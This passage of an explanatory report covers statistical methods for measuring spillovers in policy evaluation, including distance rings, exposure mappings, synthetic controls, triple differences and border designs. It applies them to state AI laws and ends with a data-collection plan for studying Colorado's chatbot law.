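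Dropping nearby places discards data, though, and leaves the spillover unmeasured. Butts therefore keeps them and sorts them into rings by distance from the nearest treated place. A single regression compares the treated places, and separately each ring, with the places beyond the last ring. The comparison for treated places estimates the total effect on them, and the comparison for each ring estimates the average spillover at that distance. If treated places also affect one another, a second set of rings, drawn among the treated places, separates the direct effect from the spillover they receive from other treated places.

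Butts used four rings, each 50 miles wide, to study the Tennessee Valley Authority, and estimated changes in employment per decade from 1940 to 2000 relative to counties more than 200 miles away.

| Counties | Farm jobs | Manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the program's area | −7.4% | +3.5% |
| Up to 50 miles away | −3.7% | −2.0% |
| 50 to 100 miles | −1.6% | −2.5% |
| 100 to 150 miles | −3.0% | −3.3% |
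| 150 to 200 miles | −1.6% | −3.0% |

The manufacturing column casts doubt on the method's assumption that spillovers end by 200 miles, because the losses don't fade with distance and are larger in the outermost ring than in the innermost. If counties beyond 200 miles had also lost 2 points per decade because of the program, every figure in the column would be 2 points too high and the gain inside the area would be only 1.5%. Counties in the outer rings may also have been growing more slowly for reasons unrelated to the program, in which case the ring estimates reflect a difference in trends.

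Spillovers can also take time to show up in the data. When Butts looked only at 1940 to 1960, none of the estimates for the rings differed significantly from zero for either kind of job. Someone who tested for spillovers soon after the program began could have wrongly concluded that the neighboring counties were unaffected.

### Many adopters and an exposure mapping

Once many places have a policy, distance to the nearest adopter may not be enough to describe how much other places' laws affect a given place. A researcher then needs an exposure mapping, which is a stated rule for summarizing that influence. The summary could be whether there is an adopter within 75 miles, the number of adopters nearby, or a score that fades with distance or time.

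Hayato Tagawa builds a method for staggered adoption around such a mapping in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*. It works as follows:

1. Choose the mapping before looking at the outcomes, and a starting year in which nobody had the policy or any exposure to it.
2. For each group of adopters, measure the change in the outcome since that year.
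3. Subtract the change among similar places that never adopted and had no exposure. This gives the total effect.
4. Go back to the adopters' change and subtract instead the change among never-adopters with the *same* exposure as the adopters. This gives the direct effect.
5. The total effect minus the direct effect is the spillover on the adopters.

Besides parallel trends, the method assumes that the exposure mapping captures everything about other places' policies that affects the outcome, and that every level of exposure used in the comparisons includes places that never adopt the policy.

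Tagawa tested the method on Community Health Centers, which began bringing low-cost care to poor parts of the United States in 1965. Early centers also ran satellite clinics, mobile units and transport, so they could serve people in other counties. The data cover 114 counties that got their first center between 1965 and 1974 and 2,423 that never got one. A county counts as exposed if another county within 75 miles has a center. The outcome is deaths per 100,000 people aged 50 and over.

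| Years since the center opened | Total effect | Direct effect | Spillover | Ordinary difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −67 | −18 | −49 | −24 |
| 2 | −140 | −50 | −90 | −63 |
| 4 | −233 | −74 | −159 | −75 |

The ordinary estimate stays close to the direct effect throughout. It would have been roughly right for a county deciding whether to open a center, but a federal official using it to judge the whole program would have counted only about a third of the benefit.

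That reading depends on the spillover being real, and the estimate looks suspiciously large. By the fourth year, counties with a center had apparently gained twice as much from other counties' centers as from their own. Tagawa estimates the total effect by comparing counties that had a center with counties that never had one and were more than 75 miles from any center. As centers spread, those comparison counties became fewer and probably more remote. If death rates were falling more slowly there for other reasons, the method would count the difference as a spillover. Tagawa adjusted for 1960 characteristics such as income, schooling and the number of doctors, and found no significant difference in earlier trends. But for the total effect, the comparison of earlier trends covers only 1960 to 1964, before any center opened.

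### Repairing a synthetic control

Dropping exposed places is a bigger problem in a synthetic control, because they are often the best match. In a well-known study of German reunification, Austria had a weight of 0.42 in the synthetic West Germany, and reunification may well have affected Austria's economy. Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, found that leaving Austria out made the match much worse and made the estimated loss of GDP per person about 42% larger, on average, than under their own method, which keeps Austria in.

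Their method builds a synthetic control for the treated place and another for each place that the policy may have affected, with all of them allowed as donors for one another. Each resulting gap mixes several effects, but the researcher knows the weights and can work backward. Suppose a rule on hiring software lowers AI use by 6 points in the regulated state and by 2 points in one exposed state. The exposed state has a weight of 0.4 in the synthetic version of the regulated state, and the regulated state has a weight of 0.3 in the synthetic version of the exposed one. (All the figures are invented.) Then

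gap in the regulated state = total effect − 0.4 × spillover = −6 + 0.8 = −5.2

gap in the exposed state = spillover − 0.3 × total effect = −2 + 1.8 = −0.2

The researcher sees only the two gaps and the two weights, but these give two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is −6 and −2. On its own, the exposed state's gap of −0.2 would have wrongly suggested that the rule barely affected that state.

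Di Stefano and Mellace must assume that they have listed every affected place and that each synthetic control would have tracked its place well without the policy. The correction becomes unstable when affected places have large weights in each other's synthetic controls. If the regulated state and another affected state each had a weight of 0.9 in the other's synthetic control, an error of 1 point in the regulated state's gap would become an error of more than 5 points in the estimated effect.

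Cao and Dowd similarly start with a synthetic control for every state. The researcher then specifies a pattern for the spillovers, for example that they can be any size in listed states and are zero elsewhere, or that they shrink with distance. The method finds the effects that, when subtracted from the outcomes after the law, best restore the relationships that existed between states before the law. Cao and Dowd also provide a test that can reject a wrong pattern. In addition, they provide a number that researchers can compute from their own data, which approaches zero when the pattern is nearly impossible to estimate.

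Two reasonable corrections for spillovers moved the result of the same study of California's tobacco program in different directions. As an earlier section described, Cao and Dowd's correction made the program's early effects smaller. Melnychuk (2024), in *Synthetic Controls with Spillover Effects*, used their list of exposed states with a different correction, which raised the estimated average fall in sales for 1989 to 2000 from 19.0 to 28.5 packs per person a year. Melnychuk's correction replaces each exposed state with a synthetic copy made from unaffected states, so the comparison rests on unaffected states alone. The estimate may be larger only because those states match California less well.

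Melnychuk also compared the methods on simulated data, where the right answer is known. The simulations covered 384 combinations of settings, such as the size of the spillover and the share of donors affected, each with only five or nine donors. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Outcomes that vary around a stable level | Outcomes that drift over time |
|---|---|---|
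| Ignore the spillovers | 3.57 | 3.56 |
| Drop the affected donors | 3.99 | 2.59 |
| Cao and Dowd | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| Di Stefano and Mellace | 2.42 | 2.54 |

In Melnychuk's simulations, dropping the affected donors worked worse than ignoring spillovers when outcomes were stable. When outcomes drifted, which is closer to how AI use behaves, dropping them worked nearly as well as the best correction. These results are optimistic for every method except the one that ignores spillovers, because the simulations supplied the exact list of donors the treatment had affected.

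### When nobody knows which states the rule reached

In *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024) try to identify the affected donors from the data, since an online platform may have too many possible donors to judge one by one. Using data from before the policy, they model how each donor's value depends on all the donors' values one period earlier. They then forecast each donor's first value after the policy and drop the donor if its actual value falls outside a range that should contain it, say, 80% of the time.

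A bad forecast does not show what caused the change. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee have to assume that no other shock arrived at the same time, which is a strong assumption for AI use. If a popular new model came out in the month a state's rule began, forecasts would fail even in states the rule had not affected. Even with no shock, an 80% range would wrongly reject about 8 of 40 unaffected donors. Wrong rejections do little harm if the remaining donors still reflect the same underlying forces as the treated state. Keeping an affected donor because its data are too noisy to reveal the change is a more serious error, and O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee calculate limits on the bias such mistakes can cause. Averaging several months reduces the noise but leaves more time for other shocks to occur.

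*A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026; first version 2024) replaces the list of affected places with an assumption about how many there are. The method uses a long record from before the policy to estimate how strongly each place responds to forces that all the places share, such as the national economy. In unaffected places, those forces should explain the average change in outcomes from before the policy to after it. The method therefore relates each place's change to its responses to the shared forces, using a regression that follows the majority of places and ignores outliers. An outlier's distance from the fitted line is the estimate of the policy's effect there.

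This method requires at least half the places, plus one for each shared force, to be unaffected. With 50 states and three shared forces, at least 28 states must be unaffected. He and colleagues applied the method to the American embassy's move to Jerusalem and found a significant effect on conflict in Jordan. In a study of Beijing's air pollution controls, they found spillovers that matched the prevailing winds.

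The majority condition makes sense for a city's smog, but it can fail when companies comply nationwide. Suppose a rule lowers AI use by 6 points in one state and, because big sellers change their software, by 2 points in 40 others. The remaining nine states are unaffected. The regression's estimate of the normal trend would be the 2-point fall in the 40 states. It would therefore estimate a fall of 4 points in the regulated state, no spillover in the 40 states, and a rise of 2 points in the nine unaffected states.

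### Why a triple difference doesn't remove spillovers

Some rules exempt part of the population, and researchers often use the exempt group as an extra comparison. In a triple difference, they take the gap between covered and exempt groups in the regulated state and subtract the same gap in a state without the rule. This removes anything that affects both groups in a state equally. The design has become popular. De Nicolò and colleagues found 327 articles in economics journals that used the term as a keyword between 2005 and 2025, 231 of them since 2020. Some researchers use it hoping it will deal with spillovers.

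De Nicolò and colleagues prove that it doesn't. If the rule affects exempt people in the regulated state and nobody outside it,

triple difference = effect on the covered group − spillover on the exempt group

Comparing groups within one state can produce the same error as an ordinary comparison if the law also affects the comparison group. For example, an early study of state laws that made health insurance cover maternity care compared women of childbearing age with older women and men in the same state. If employers had spread part of the cost over everybody's wages, the comparison group's wages would have fallen too, and the estimated effect would have been too small.

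Effects that cross state lines add a second error. Suppose a hiring rule covers large employers and exempts small ones. The rule lowers AI use by 6 points among large employers in its own state, and changes that sellers make in response lower it by 2 points among large employers in other states.

| Effect of the rule | Large employers | Small employers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated state | −6 | 0 | −6 |
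| Other states | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Triple difference | | | **−4** |

The extra comparison does not help here, because the spillover reached only the group that the rule covers. If it also lowered AI use by 1 point among small employers in the regulated state, the estimate would shrink to −3. The GDPR study that used North American users in a triple difference could have had the same problem. The errors can cancel, for example if exempt groups in both places change by the same amount, but a researcher could not tell whether they had.

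In their study of the Campania economic zone, De Nicolò and colleagues allowed for spillovers by splitting the exempt group in both regions into those the policy might affect and those it can't, and using only the latter as the comparison. The method still assumes that the policy's effects don't cross from one region to the other, which is the main spillover concern for most AI rules.

### An exposure mapping for an AI rule

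A ring of 75 miles suits a health center because patients have to get there. A chatbot operator in San Francisco serves Maine as easily as Nevada, so a mapping for an AI rule should follow the firms. One candidate is the share of a state's AI services that comes from firms that also serve the regulated state:

exposure of a state = sum over firms of (the firm's share of AI services in the state × 1 if it also serves the regulated state, 0 if it doesn't)

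If Colorado is the regulated state, the result might look like this. (The figures are invented, but a few national firms supply most of the market for many AI services.)

| State | From firms that also serve Colorado | From firms that don't | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Ohio | 97% | 3% | 0.97 |
| Wyoming | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |

Suppose every other state falls between 0.95 and 0.99. Dropping the exposed states would then leave none. All 49 states would be in the same ring, and Tagawa's method would have no unexposed never-adopters for estimating the total effect. Di Stefano and Mellace's method requires some unaffected donors, and He and colleagues' method requires more than half of the states to be unaffected. Cao and Dowd's method can't solve the case in which the rule affects every donor equally, and this example would be close to that case.

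Exposure differs too little between states to give a precise estimate of the spillover. If the spillover is proportional to exposure and would be −2 points at an exposure of 1, it is −1.90 points in Massachusetts and −1.98 in Wyoming. The whole estimate would rest on that difference of 0.08 points. Survey error and local events might move each state's figure by about 2 points, which is typical of a survey of 1,000 employers a year. With 49 states spread evenly between 0.95 and 0.99, the estimated spillover at full exposure would then have a standard error of about 25 points, compared with about 1 point if exposure ranged evenly from 0 to 1. The researcher would also have no data below 0.95 to check whether the spillover is proportional to exposure.

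The mapping is also crude, because a firm that serves Colorado doesn't necessarily follow Colorado's rule in Ohio. A better measure would count only firms that actually extended the rule to other states, which researchers can check by visiting a service from several states. That might lower exposure from 0.97 to 0.40 for a duty such as explaining decisions. But exposure still wouldn't vary much between states, since the same national firms would account for most of the 0.40 in each. The measure would also depend on how firms reacted to the law, whereas Tagawa requires a mapping built from information that predates the law.

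Uniform exposure does leave the direct effect within reach once many states have a rule, because the spillovers then cancel.

Exposure would vary much more for rules on businesses that operate in some states and not in others. Connecticut's restriction on AI-driven dynamic pricing is a good candidate. A supermarket chain with stores in Connecticut may well have stores in Rhode Island but none in Oregon, so such chains' share of a state's grocery sales could range from most of the market to almost nothing. Rules for employers and lenders fall somewhere in between, because many of these businesses are regional even if their software isn't. For data center rules, distance may be a reasonable guide to exposure, since a company that avoids one state often wants land and power nearby.

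More variation in exposure brings back the problem with the health centers. The states most exposed to Connecticut's rule would be in New England and the least exposed in the West, so a researcher would have to assume that grocery prices in the two regions would otherwise have moved together.

### One or a few regulated states

Correcting for spillovers makes an estimate less precise, even when the correction works. Adding the rings raised the standard error for manufacturing jobs in the Tennessee Valley from 1.6 to 2.2 points. In the health center study, the 95% interval for the total effect in the fourth year ran from −325 to −141, nearly four times as wide as the ordinary estimate's. Those studies had hundreds or thousands of counties, while a study of state AI rules has only 50 states. When Tagawa simulated the method with 200 or 500 places, the 95% intervals contained the true value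 between 88% and 94% of the time.

The number of *regulated* states is usually a tighter limit. Austin, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Which Policy Works, and Where?*, warn against averaging over all the places that adopted a law at the same time. In 2007, Saskatchewan and Manitoba both began tax rebates for graduates who stayed in the province. Saskatchewan refunded all tuition, up to $20,000, while Manitoba refunded 60%, up to $25,000. An average for the four states whose AI rules start on 1 January 2027 would combine laws that differ far more, mixing safety plans for frontier models with protections for chatbot users.

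Estimating each state's effect separately fixes that but requires each state's own trend to be parallel to its comparison group's. In an average, one state drifting above its comparison group can offset another drifting below.

Uncertainty is also hard to measure when few states have the law or few comparison states remain. A common method, the jackknife, re-estimates the effect leaving out one state at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. This fails with a single regulated state, because leaving that state out leaves no effect to estimate. Austin and colleagues tested the jackknife and an alternative, randomization inference, on American survey data with made-up laws that had no effect. The jackknife too often indicated an effect when there were few states of either kind.

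Randomization inference reassigns the law to states that didn't pass it and measures how often their estimated effects are as large as the real one, much as Abadie and colleagues did for California. It gave false alarms about 5% of the time for averages over several states, as it should. For single states, it was too strict when only one state adopted at each date, so it would miss some real effects. With one regulated state out of 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 50.

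Austin and colleagues assume that no effects cross state lines. When effects do cross, they can distort the benchmark that the pretend laws provide. If sellers respond to Colorado's rule by cutting AI use sharply in some states and hardly at all in others, the differences between those states grow, and Colorado's effect is harder to detect. If the responses are the same everywhere, the benchmark is unaffected but the estimate for Colorado shrinks.

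Cao and Dowd compare periods rather than states, testing whether the gap after the law is unusually large relative to the ordinary prediction errors in the same states before it. This requires a long and stable record, which the tobacco study had and AI rules mostly lack. With only 12 months of data before a rule, a gap bigger than any of the earlier ones would still occur by chance about one time in 13. Cao and Dowd add that more years of earlier data can't remove the error in a single state's figure for a single year. If a large employer in Denver dropped its hiring software in early 2027 for reasons unrelated to the law, the estimate for Colorado would include that change.

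## Designs that do not need untouched states

The corrections in the previous section need either some states that the rule did not affect or a known pattern in how it affected different states. Researchers may have neither when a rule covers software that a few firms sell nationwide. They can instead compare firms, versions of a product, or dates. Each comparison still needs something the rule did not affect, but being unaffected is often more plausible for a firm below a legal size limit than for an entire state.

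### Firms on either side of a size limit

Many rules apply only to firms above a certain size. Firms just above and just below the limit should be alike in most other ways, so a researcher can attribute a jump in outcomes at the limit to the rule. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures the effect of the extra duties on firms near the limit. It works even when firms comply nationwide, because it compares whole firms rather than one firm's customers in different states.

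New York's RAISE Act seems to suit the design. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or risk | Smaller frontier developers | Large ones |
|---|---|---|
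| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and help pay for the state's oversight | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation | No | Yes |

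Comparing the two groups would therefore show the effect of the last four rows, not of New York's law alone. The revenue limit is the same in California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*) and Illinois (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), so a firm that crosses it does so in all three states at once. California's duties have also applied since January 2026, so large developers will face only slightly more on 1 January 2027 than they do now. January 2028 may be a better date to study, because Illinois's framework and audit duties begin then (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and neither of the other two states requires yearly audits.

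The bigger problem is that few companies train models that large, and the best-known ones are far above the $500 million limit. Because affiliates count, a small lab that a technology giant controls is above it too. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so researchers can soon count the firms above the limit. If they found three firms a little above it and three a little below, there would be only 20 ways to split the six into two groups of three. Even if every large developer did better than every small one, chance would produce that result 1 time in 20. The smaller firms may also start preparing because they expect to cross the limit within a year. They may also win customers from the larger firms, and a comparison of the two groups would count those customers twice.

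Legislators could make a limit more useful for research by setting it where many firms are close to it. The version of the act that New York passed in 2025 set the limit at $100 million spent on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A different set of firms would have been near that limit. A rule on hiring software that exempted employers with fewer than 50 workers would have thousands of firms close to the limit. But some would stop hiring at 49 to avoid the rule, so a researcher would have to check for an unusual number of employers just below 50.

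### Firms with more or fewer customers in the regulated state

A firm with most of its customers in Colorado has more reason to respond to Colorado's rules than a firm with a handful there. The state's new duties on decision software suit a comparison of this kind, because many lenders and employers are regional. The researcher measures each firm's customer share before the law, since the firm may leave the state afterward, and then estimates

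change in a firm's outcome = common change + slope × the firm's earlier share of customers in Colorado

The slope is the gap between a firm with all its customers in Colorado and a firm with none. As with the stimulus checks, it leaves out any effect the law had on all lenders alike, because that effect is part of the change common to all firms.

The formula also assumes that the response grows in a straight line with the share. As an earlier section showed, a firm may keep separate versions until most of its customers live in states with the rule and then give everyone the same terms. Four invented lenders that behave this way would look like this:

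| Applicants in Colorado | Applicants anywhere who can get a human review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% |

A straight line through these points predicts that a lender with only Colorado applicants would offer reviews to 124% of them. Haanwinckel (2023), in *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects of a national minimum wage?*, studied a similar design, which compares regions by how strongly one national minimum wage affects them. The usual versions were vulnerable to bias from assuming the wrong shape of curve and from measurement error. Measurement error would matter here too, because private firms rarely publish the share of their customers in each state. If random errors in the shares vary as much as the true shares do, the estimated slope is about half the real one.

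Researchers can also use customer shares to look for spillovers. If lenders with a larger share of Colorado applicants also offer more human reviews in Utah, they are probably extending Colorado's rule.

### One product in two versions

When a chatbot operator adds strict age checks only in the states that require them, a researcher can measure the effect of the checks on that app's users. The researcher compares teenagers' use of the app in states with and without the checks, before and after the operator adds them. If the operator releases a better model, it probably does so in every state at once, so the comparison removes the effect of the release. The researcher has to test the app from both kinds of state to confirm that it differs between them.

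The design's weakness is that operators choose whether to make two versions. Those that would lose the most teenagers have the most reason to limit the checks to states that require them. Suppose ten apps have equal numbers of teenage users. Four add checks only where a law requires them and lose 30% of their teenage use there. The other six add checks everywhere and lose 10% of their teenage use.

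| Comparison | Estimated fall in teenagers' use |
|---|---|
| The four apps with two versions | 30% |
| All ten apps, states with the law against states without | 12 points |
| True average fall in a state with the law | 18% |

The comparison within apps overstates the effect here because it uses only the apps that the checks hurt most, while the ordinary comparison understates it because use also fell by 6% in the other states. A study should therefore report the share of teenagers' use that comes from its two-version apps.

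### Neighboring counties across a state line

Economists often compare counties on either side of a state border because neighboring counties tend to have similar economies. This makes the parallel trends assumption more plausible, but it can make interference worse. Researchers have developed ways to check for spillovers near a border.

The model is a study of restaurants by Dube, Lester and Reich (2010), in *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders*. They had complete data from 1990 to 2006 for 316 pairs of counties that touch across a state line. For a 10% higher minimum wage, restaurant workers' average earnings were about 1.9% higher and jobs were 0.2% higher, which is close to no effect. The usual comparison, which treats every county in the country as an equally good control, gave a loss of 1.8% of jobs. (The 95% interval for the border estimate reaches a loss of 1.8%, so it only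 just fails to rule that figure out.)

Neighboring counties don't necessarily share an economy. Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2022) point out in *What's Across the Border?* that the study's list has ten pairs between Colorado and Kansas, although no commuting zone (a group of counties with strong commuting ties) crosses that line. They repeated the analysis on the same data, comparing the two sides of commuting zones that cross state lines, and found that a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with 1.4% fewer jobs.

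In a reply, *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities* (2024), Dube, Reich and colleagues attribute the large estimated job losses to the 1990s, when restaurant jobs were already falling in the states that would later raise their minimum wages, even though wage floors hardly differed. Within commuting zones, comparing 2019 with 2013 implies a job loss of 0.7% for a 10% higher minimum wage, but comparing 2019 with 1990 implies a loss ten times as large. They then studied 45 episodes of minimum wage increases, each within a few years of its start, and found no clear job losses whether they compared border counties, commuting zones or all states. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* reports that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez disagree in a newer working paper.

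Both sides have argued mainly about trends, but spillovers could matter as much. If workers look for jobs across the border, employers there may have to raise pay too. In their 2010 study, Dube and colleagues tested for this by comparing their estimate for border counties with one for interior counties of the same states, where workers are less likely to commute across the border. A 10% higher minimum wage raised earnings by just over 1.6% in both, and the effects on jobs didn't differ significantly, so they concluded that spillovers hadn't distorted their results.

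In *Local Minimum Wage Laws, Boundary Discontinuity Methods, and Policy Spillovers*, Jardim, Long and colleagues used payroll records to see how often workers in each neighborhood of Washington State moved to jobs in Seattle, and took that rate as a measure of the neighborhood's exposure to the city's 2014 minimum wage law. In the average neighborhood outside the city, the effect on wages was half as large as in Seattle and the effect on hours was a third as large. Significant spillovers extended up to a 40-minute drive from the city. Minimum wage increases in two smaller cities, Tacoma and SeaTac, had little effect on neighboring areas.

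Connecticut's restriction on AI-driven pricing suits a border comparison because stores just inside Connecticut and just inside Rhode Island serve similar shoppers. But a chain may set prices for both states together. Comparing Rhode Island's border stores with its interior ones would detect effects from cross-border shopping, since few people drive across the state for groceries. It wouldn't detect the effect of a chain changing its software in every store, because prices at the border and in the interior would change by the same amount.

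### Random audits

A regulator with too few staff to check every firm can choose at random which ones to check, giving researchers a fair comparison between checked and unchecked firms. New York City could enforce its law on bias audits for hiring software this way instead of relying on complaints. Outsiders still couldn't tell which employers the law covers, but random selection would put roughly the same share of exempt employers in both groups.

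The comparison measures the effect of being checked, not of having the law. It also fails if employers that the city doesn't check hear about the checks and react. Regulators can measure that reaction by holding two lotteries. They first assign each area a share of employers to check, and then pick the employers within each area. Researchers would look for posted bias audits in every area, and might find this (the figures are invented):

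| Employers the city checks in the area | Checked employers that post an audit | Other employers that post an audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5% |
| 20% | 45% | 10% |
| 60% | 55% | 25% |

In the areas with the most checks, 55% of checked employers post an audit, compared with 25% of their unchecked neighbors. This 30-point difference leaves out the neighbors' own 20-point rise from the 5% rate in areas with no checks. Because 60% of employers in the most-checked areas are checked, 43% of all employers there post an audit (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 25), 38 points more than in areas with no checks. The 20-point rise could be measured only because the city treated areas differently.

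This works only if the areas are separate, and AI rules make that difficult. An employer with offices in Queens and Manhattan would react in both, and a software seller that fixes its product after one client's check fixes it for all of them. Regulators could hold the first lottery among sellers instead, so that all clients of one seller get the same chance of a check. But if three sellers have most of the market, there are very few sellers to randomize. The same problem rules out this design for frontier developers. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, but it will have too few large developers to randomize.

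### Company launches in stages

Companies often release a feature in some places before others, and researchers can use the later places as a comparison. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. It launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October and in Australia eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and compared how petitions in the early-launch countries and Australia changed between the period before any access and those eleven weeks.

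The study leaves out the 26 weeks before the full launch, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users and changing its instructions. Nobody outside the company knew who had access then, so including those weeks would have mixed treated and untreated users.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the median petition | +54 words (from 110) | 47 to 60 |
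| Average similarity between petitions | +0.056 (from 0.240) | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 |

Petitions got longer and more alike, and they did no better. Trends were similar before the launch and again after Australia got the tool, which supports the comparison. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results. The study measures the effect of access to the tool, though Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions by people who had access.

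Australians could use ChatGPT throughout. That doesn't bias the estimate if people in the other three countries used outside AI tools equally often, which the researchers assume. They found similar levels of AI text in all the countries before the launch. But if Americans stopped using ChatGPT for petitions because they now had a built-in tool, the study measures what the built-in tool added. Australia is also the only comparison country in the main analysis, so events there could bias the estimate. It held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the period, which may have changed what people petitioned about and how many readers commented.

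A launch shows the effect of a product, so it helps most with a rule that adds, removes or delays a feature. Some chatbot laws, for example, require reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. If an operator introduced the reminders in some states months before others, researchers could measure their effect on users, even if every state eventually got them. The comparison fails if the company picks the first states because of how people there use the product, or if it changes something else on the same day.

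### When a rule stops

When a repeal, court order or federal override ends a state's AI rule, researchers have a second change to study. If the rule lowered AI use when it began, use should recover when it ends. A coincidence could explain one of these movements but is much less likely to explain both. This test is especially useful when firms comply nationwide, because AI use then changes across the whole country at both dates and comparing states cannot reveal the effect.

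Minimum wage research has two examples. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, and federal increases in 1996 and 1997 closed the gap between its minimum and Pennsylvania's. Card and Krueger returned to the two states with payroll records and found no significant effect of the 1992 increase on restaurant jobs, and similar results when the gap closed. In SeaTac, the small city around Seattle's airport, voters set a $15 minimum for transport and hospitality workers. A county court ruled in December 2013 that the minimum didn't cover workers at the airport, and the state's supreme court ruled in August 2015 that it did. Hotels outside the airport had to pay the $15 minimum throughout, so a researcher could compare the two groups before and after the second ruling.

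The design suits AI rules that impose duties a firm can quickly stop performing, such as showing a notice or checking ages. If Congress overrode the states' chatbot laws, researchers could check which operators removed their notices and whether they removed them everywhere. The design doesn't suit rules that require safety testing or published safety plans, because ending the rule doesn't undo tests already run or what people have learned from plans they have read.

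Firms may also leave a change in place because they expect the rule to return. When a court suspended Indiana's age-verification law, Pornhub apparently kept its block. Someone who saw no recovery could have concluded that the law had never had an effect. Colorado's first AI act is even harder to study this way, because its duties never began and firms could reverse only their preparations.

### Stating a range

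Sometimes none of these designs is available and a researcher has only the comparison between states. It is still possible to report every effect that fits the comparison. Let *s* be the spillover on the comparison states as a share of the total effect in the regulated state. Then

estimate = total effect − *s* × total effect

total effect = estimate ÷ (1 − *s*)

This is what the formula gives for the hiring example, where the estimate was minus 4 points:

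| *s* | What the other states did | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Moved just as far in the opposite direction | −2 |
| 0 | Nothing | −4 |
| 1/3 | Moved a third as far in the same direction | −6 |
| 1/2 | Moved half as far | −8 |
| 0.9 | Moved nearly as far | −40 |
| 1 | Moved exactly as far | No answer |

The Seattle results suggest that realistic values of *s* are a half for wages and a third for hours. An estimate from comparing Seattle with the average neighborhood elsewhere in the state would then have to be multiplied by 2 for wages and 1.5 for hours.

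As *s* approaches 1, the total effect could be almost anything, and the limits on possible outcomes narrow the range only a little. AI use in the regulated state was 42% with the rule and couldn't have exceeded 100% without it, so the rule can't have lowered AI use by more than 58 points. That rules out values of *s* between 0.93 and 1. When *s* is above 1, the total effect has the opposite sign from the estimate. In the earlier example of wrongful rejections, *s* was 3, so the estimate of −2 implies a total effect of −2 ÷ (1 − 3) = +1.

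Sampling error grows by the same factor. If the estimate of −4 has a 95% interval from −6 to −2 and *s* could be anywhere from 0 to a half, the total effect could be anywhere from −12 to −2. An estimate of zero stays zero after the division, but its interval still widens. If that interval runs from −2 to 2 and *s* might be 0.9, the total effect could be as large as 20 points in either direction.

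Rubinstein and colleagues also recommend ranges in studies of state policy. They let the trends in the regulated state and its comparison group differ by up to a stated amount, and use pre-law data to decide how large that amount could be. In their simulations, this identified the sign of a state's effect more reliably than the usual estimates for groups of similar states. Their method assumes that no effects cross state lines, so a study may also need to correct for those effects. If the trends could have drifted apart by a point either way, the −4 becomes a range of −5 to −3. Allowing *s* to be between 0 and a third widens that range to −7.5 to −3.

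Product tests can help researchers choose *s*, but earlier data can't, because the spillover starts with the rule. Suppose researchers test hiring software in several states before and after a rule begins. Sellers with 40% of the regulated state's market change their product there. Of those 40 percentage points, 10 belong to sellers that also change it in Ohio, 20 to sellers that don't, and 10 to sellers that won't allow tests there. If the change matters equally to employers in both states and each seller has the same market share in both, *s* is between 10/40 and 20/40. This narrows the total effect to between −5.3 and −8.

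Such checks show only whether a company complies nationwide. A seller could pass them and still cut its prices in Ohio to replace customers it lost elsewhere, so researchers also need prices and sales by state. As in the hiring example, even a small rise in sales in other states can cancel a rule's national effect.

### A study plan for Colorado's chatbot law

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, with its age estimates and protections for teenagers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is a better candidate for a study than the RAISE Act because there are more chatbot operators than frontier developers, and they could plausibly treat Coloradans differently. Its effects also show up in the chatbots, which researchers can test without an operator's help. Most of the necessary data will be lost unless someone collects them before the law takes effect.

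| Collect in December | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|
| How each app responds to the same test conversations | Old versions of an online app disappear |
| How much teenagers in each state use each app | Some will move to apps that ignore the law |
| Each app's share of users in Colorado | The law may change it |
| Changes that operators have already made | Some will have prepared early |

The tests come first because they need no recruitment. Researchers would list about 20 apps, including small ones that teenagers might move to. For each app, adult testers would open accounts with a stated age of 15 and others with a stated age of 30, and then hold the same scripted conversations from seven states:

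- Colorado, and Connecticut, whose own chatbot law starts on the same day.
- California and New York, whose chatbot laws are older.
- Three states with no chatbot law, chosen by reading their statutes and not from a tracker's list.

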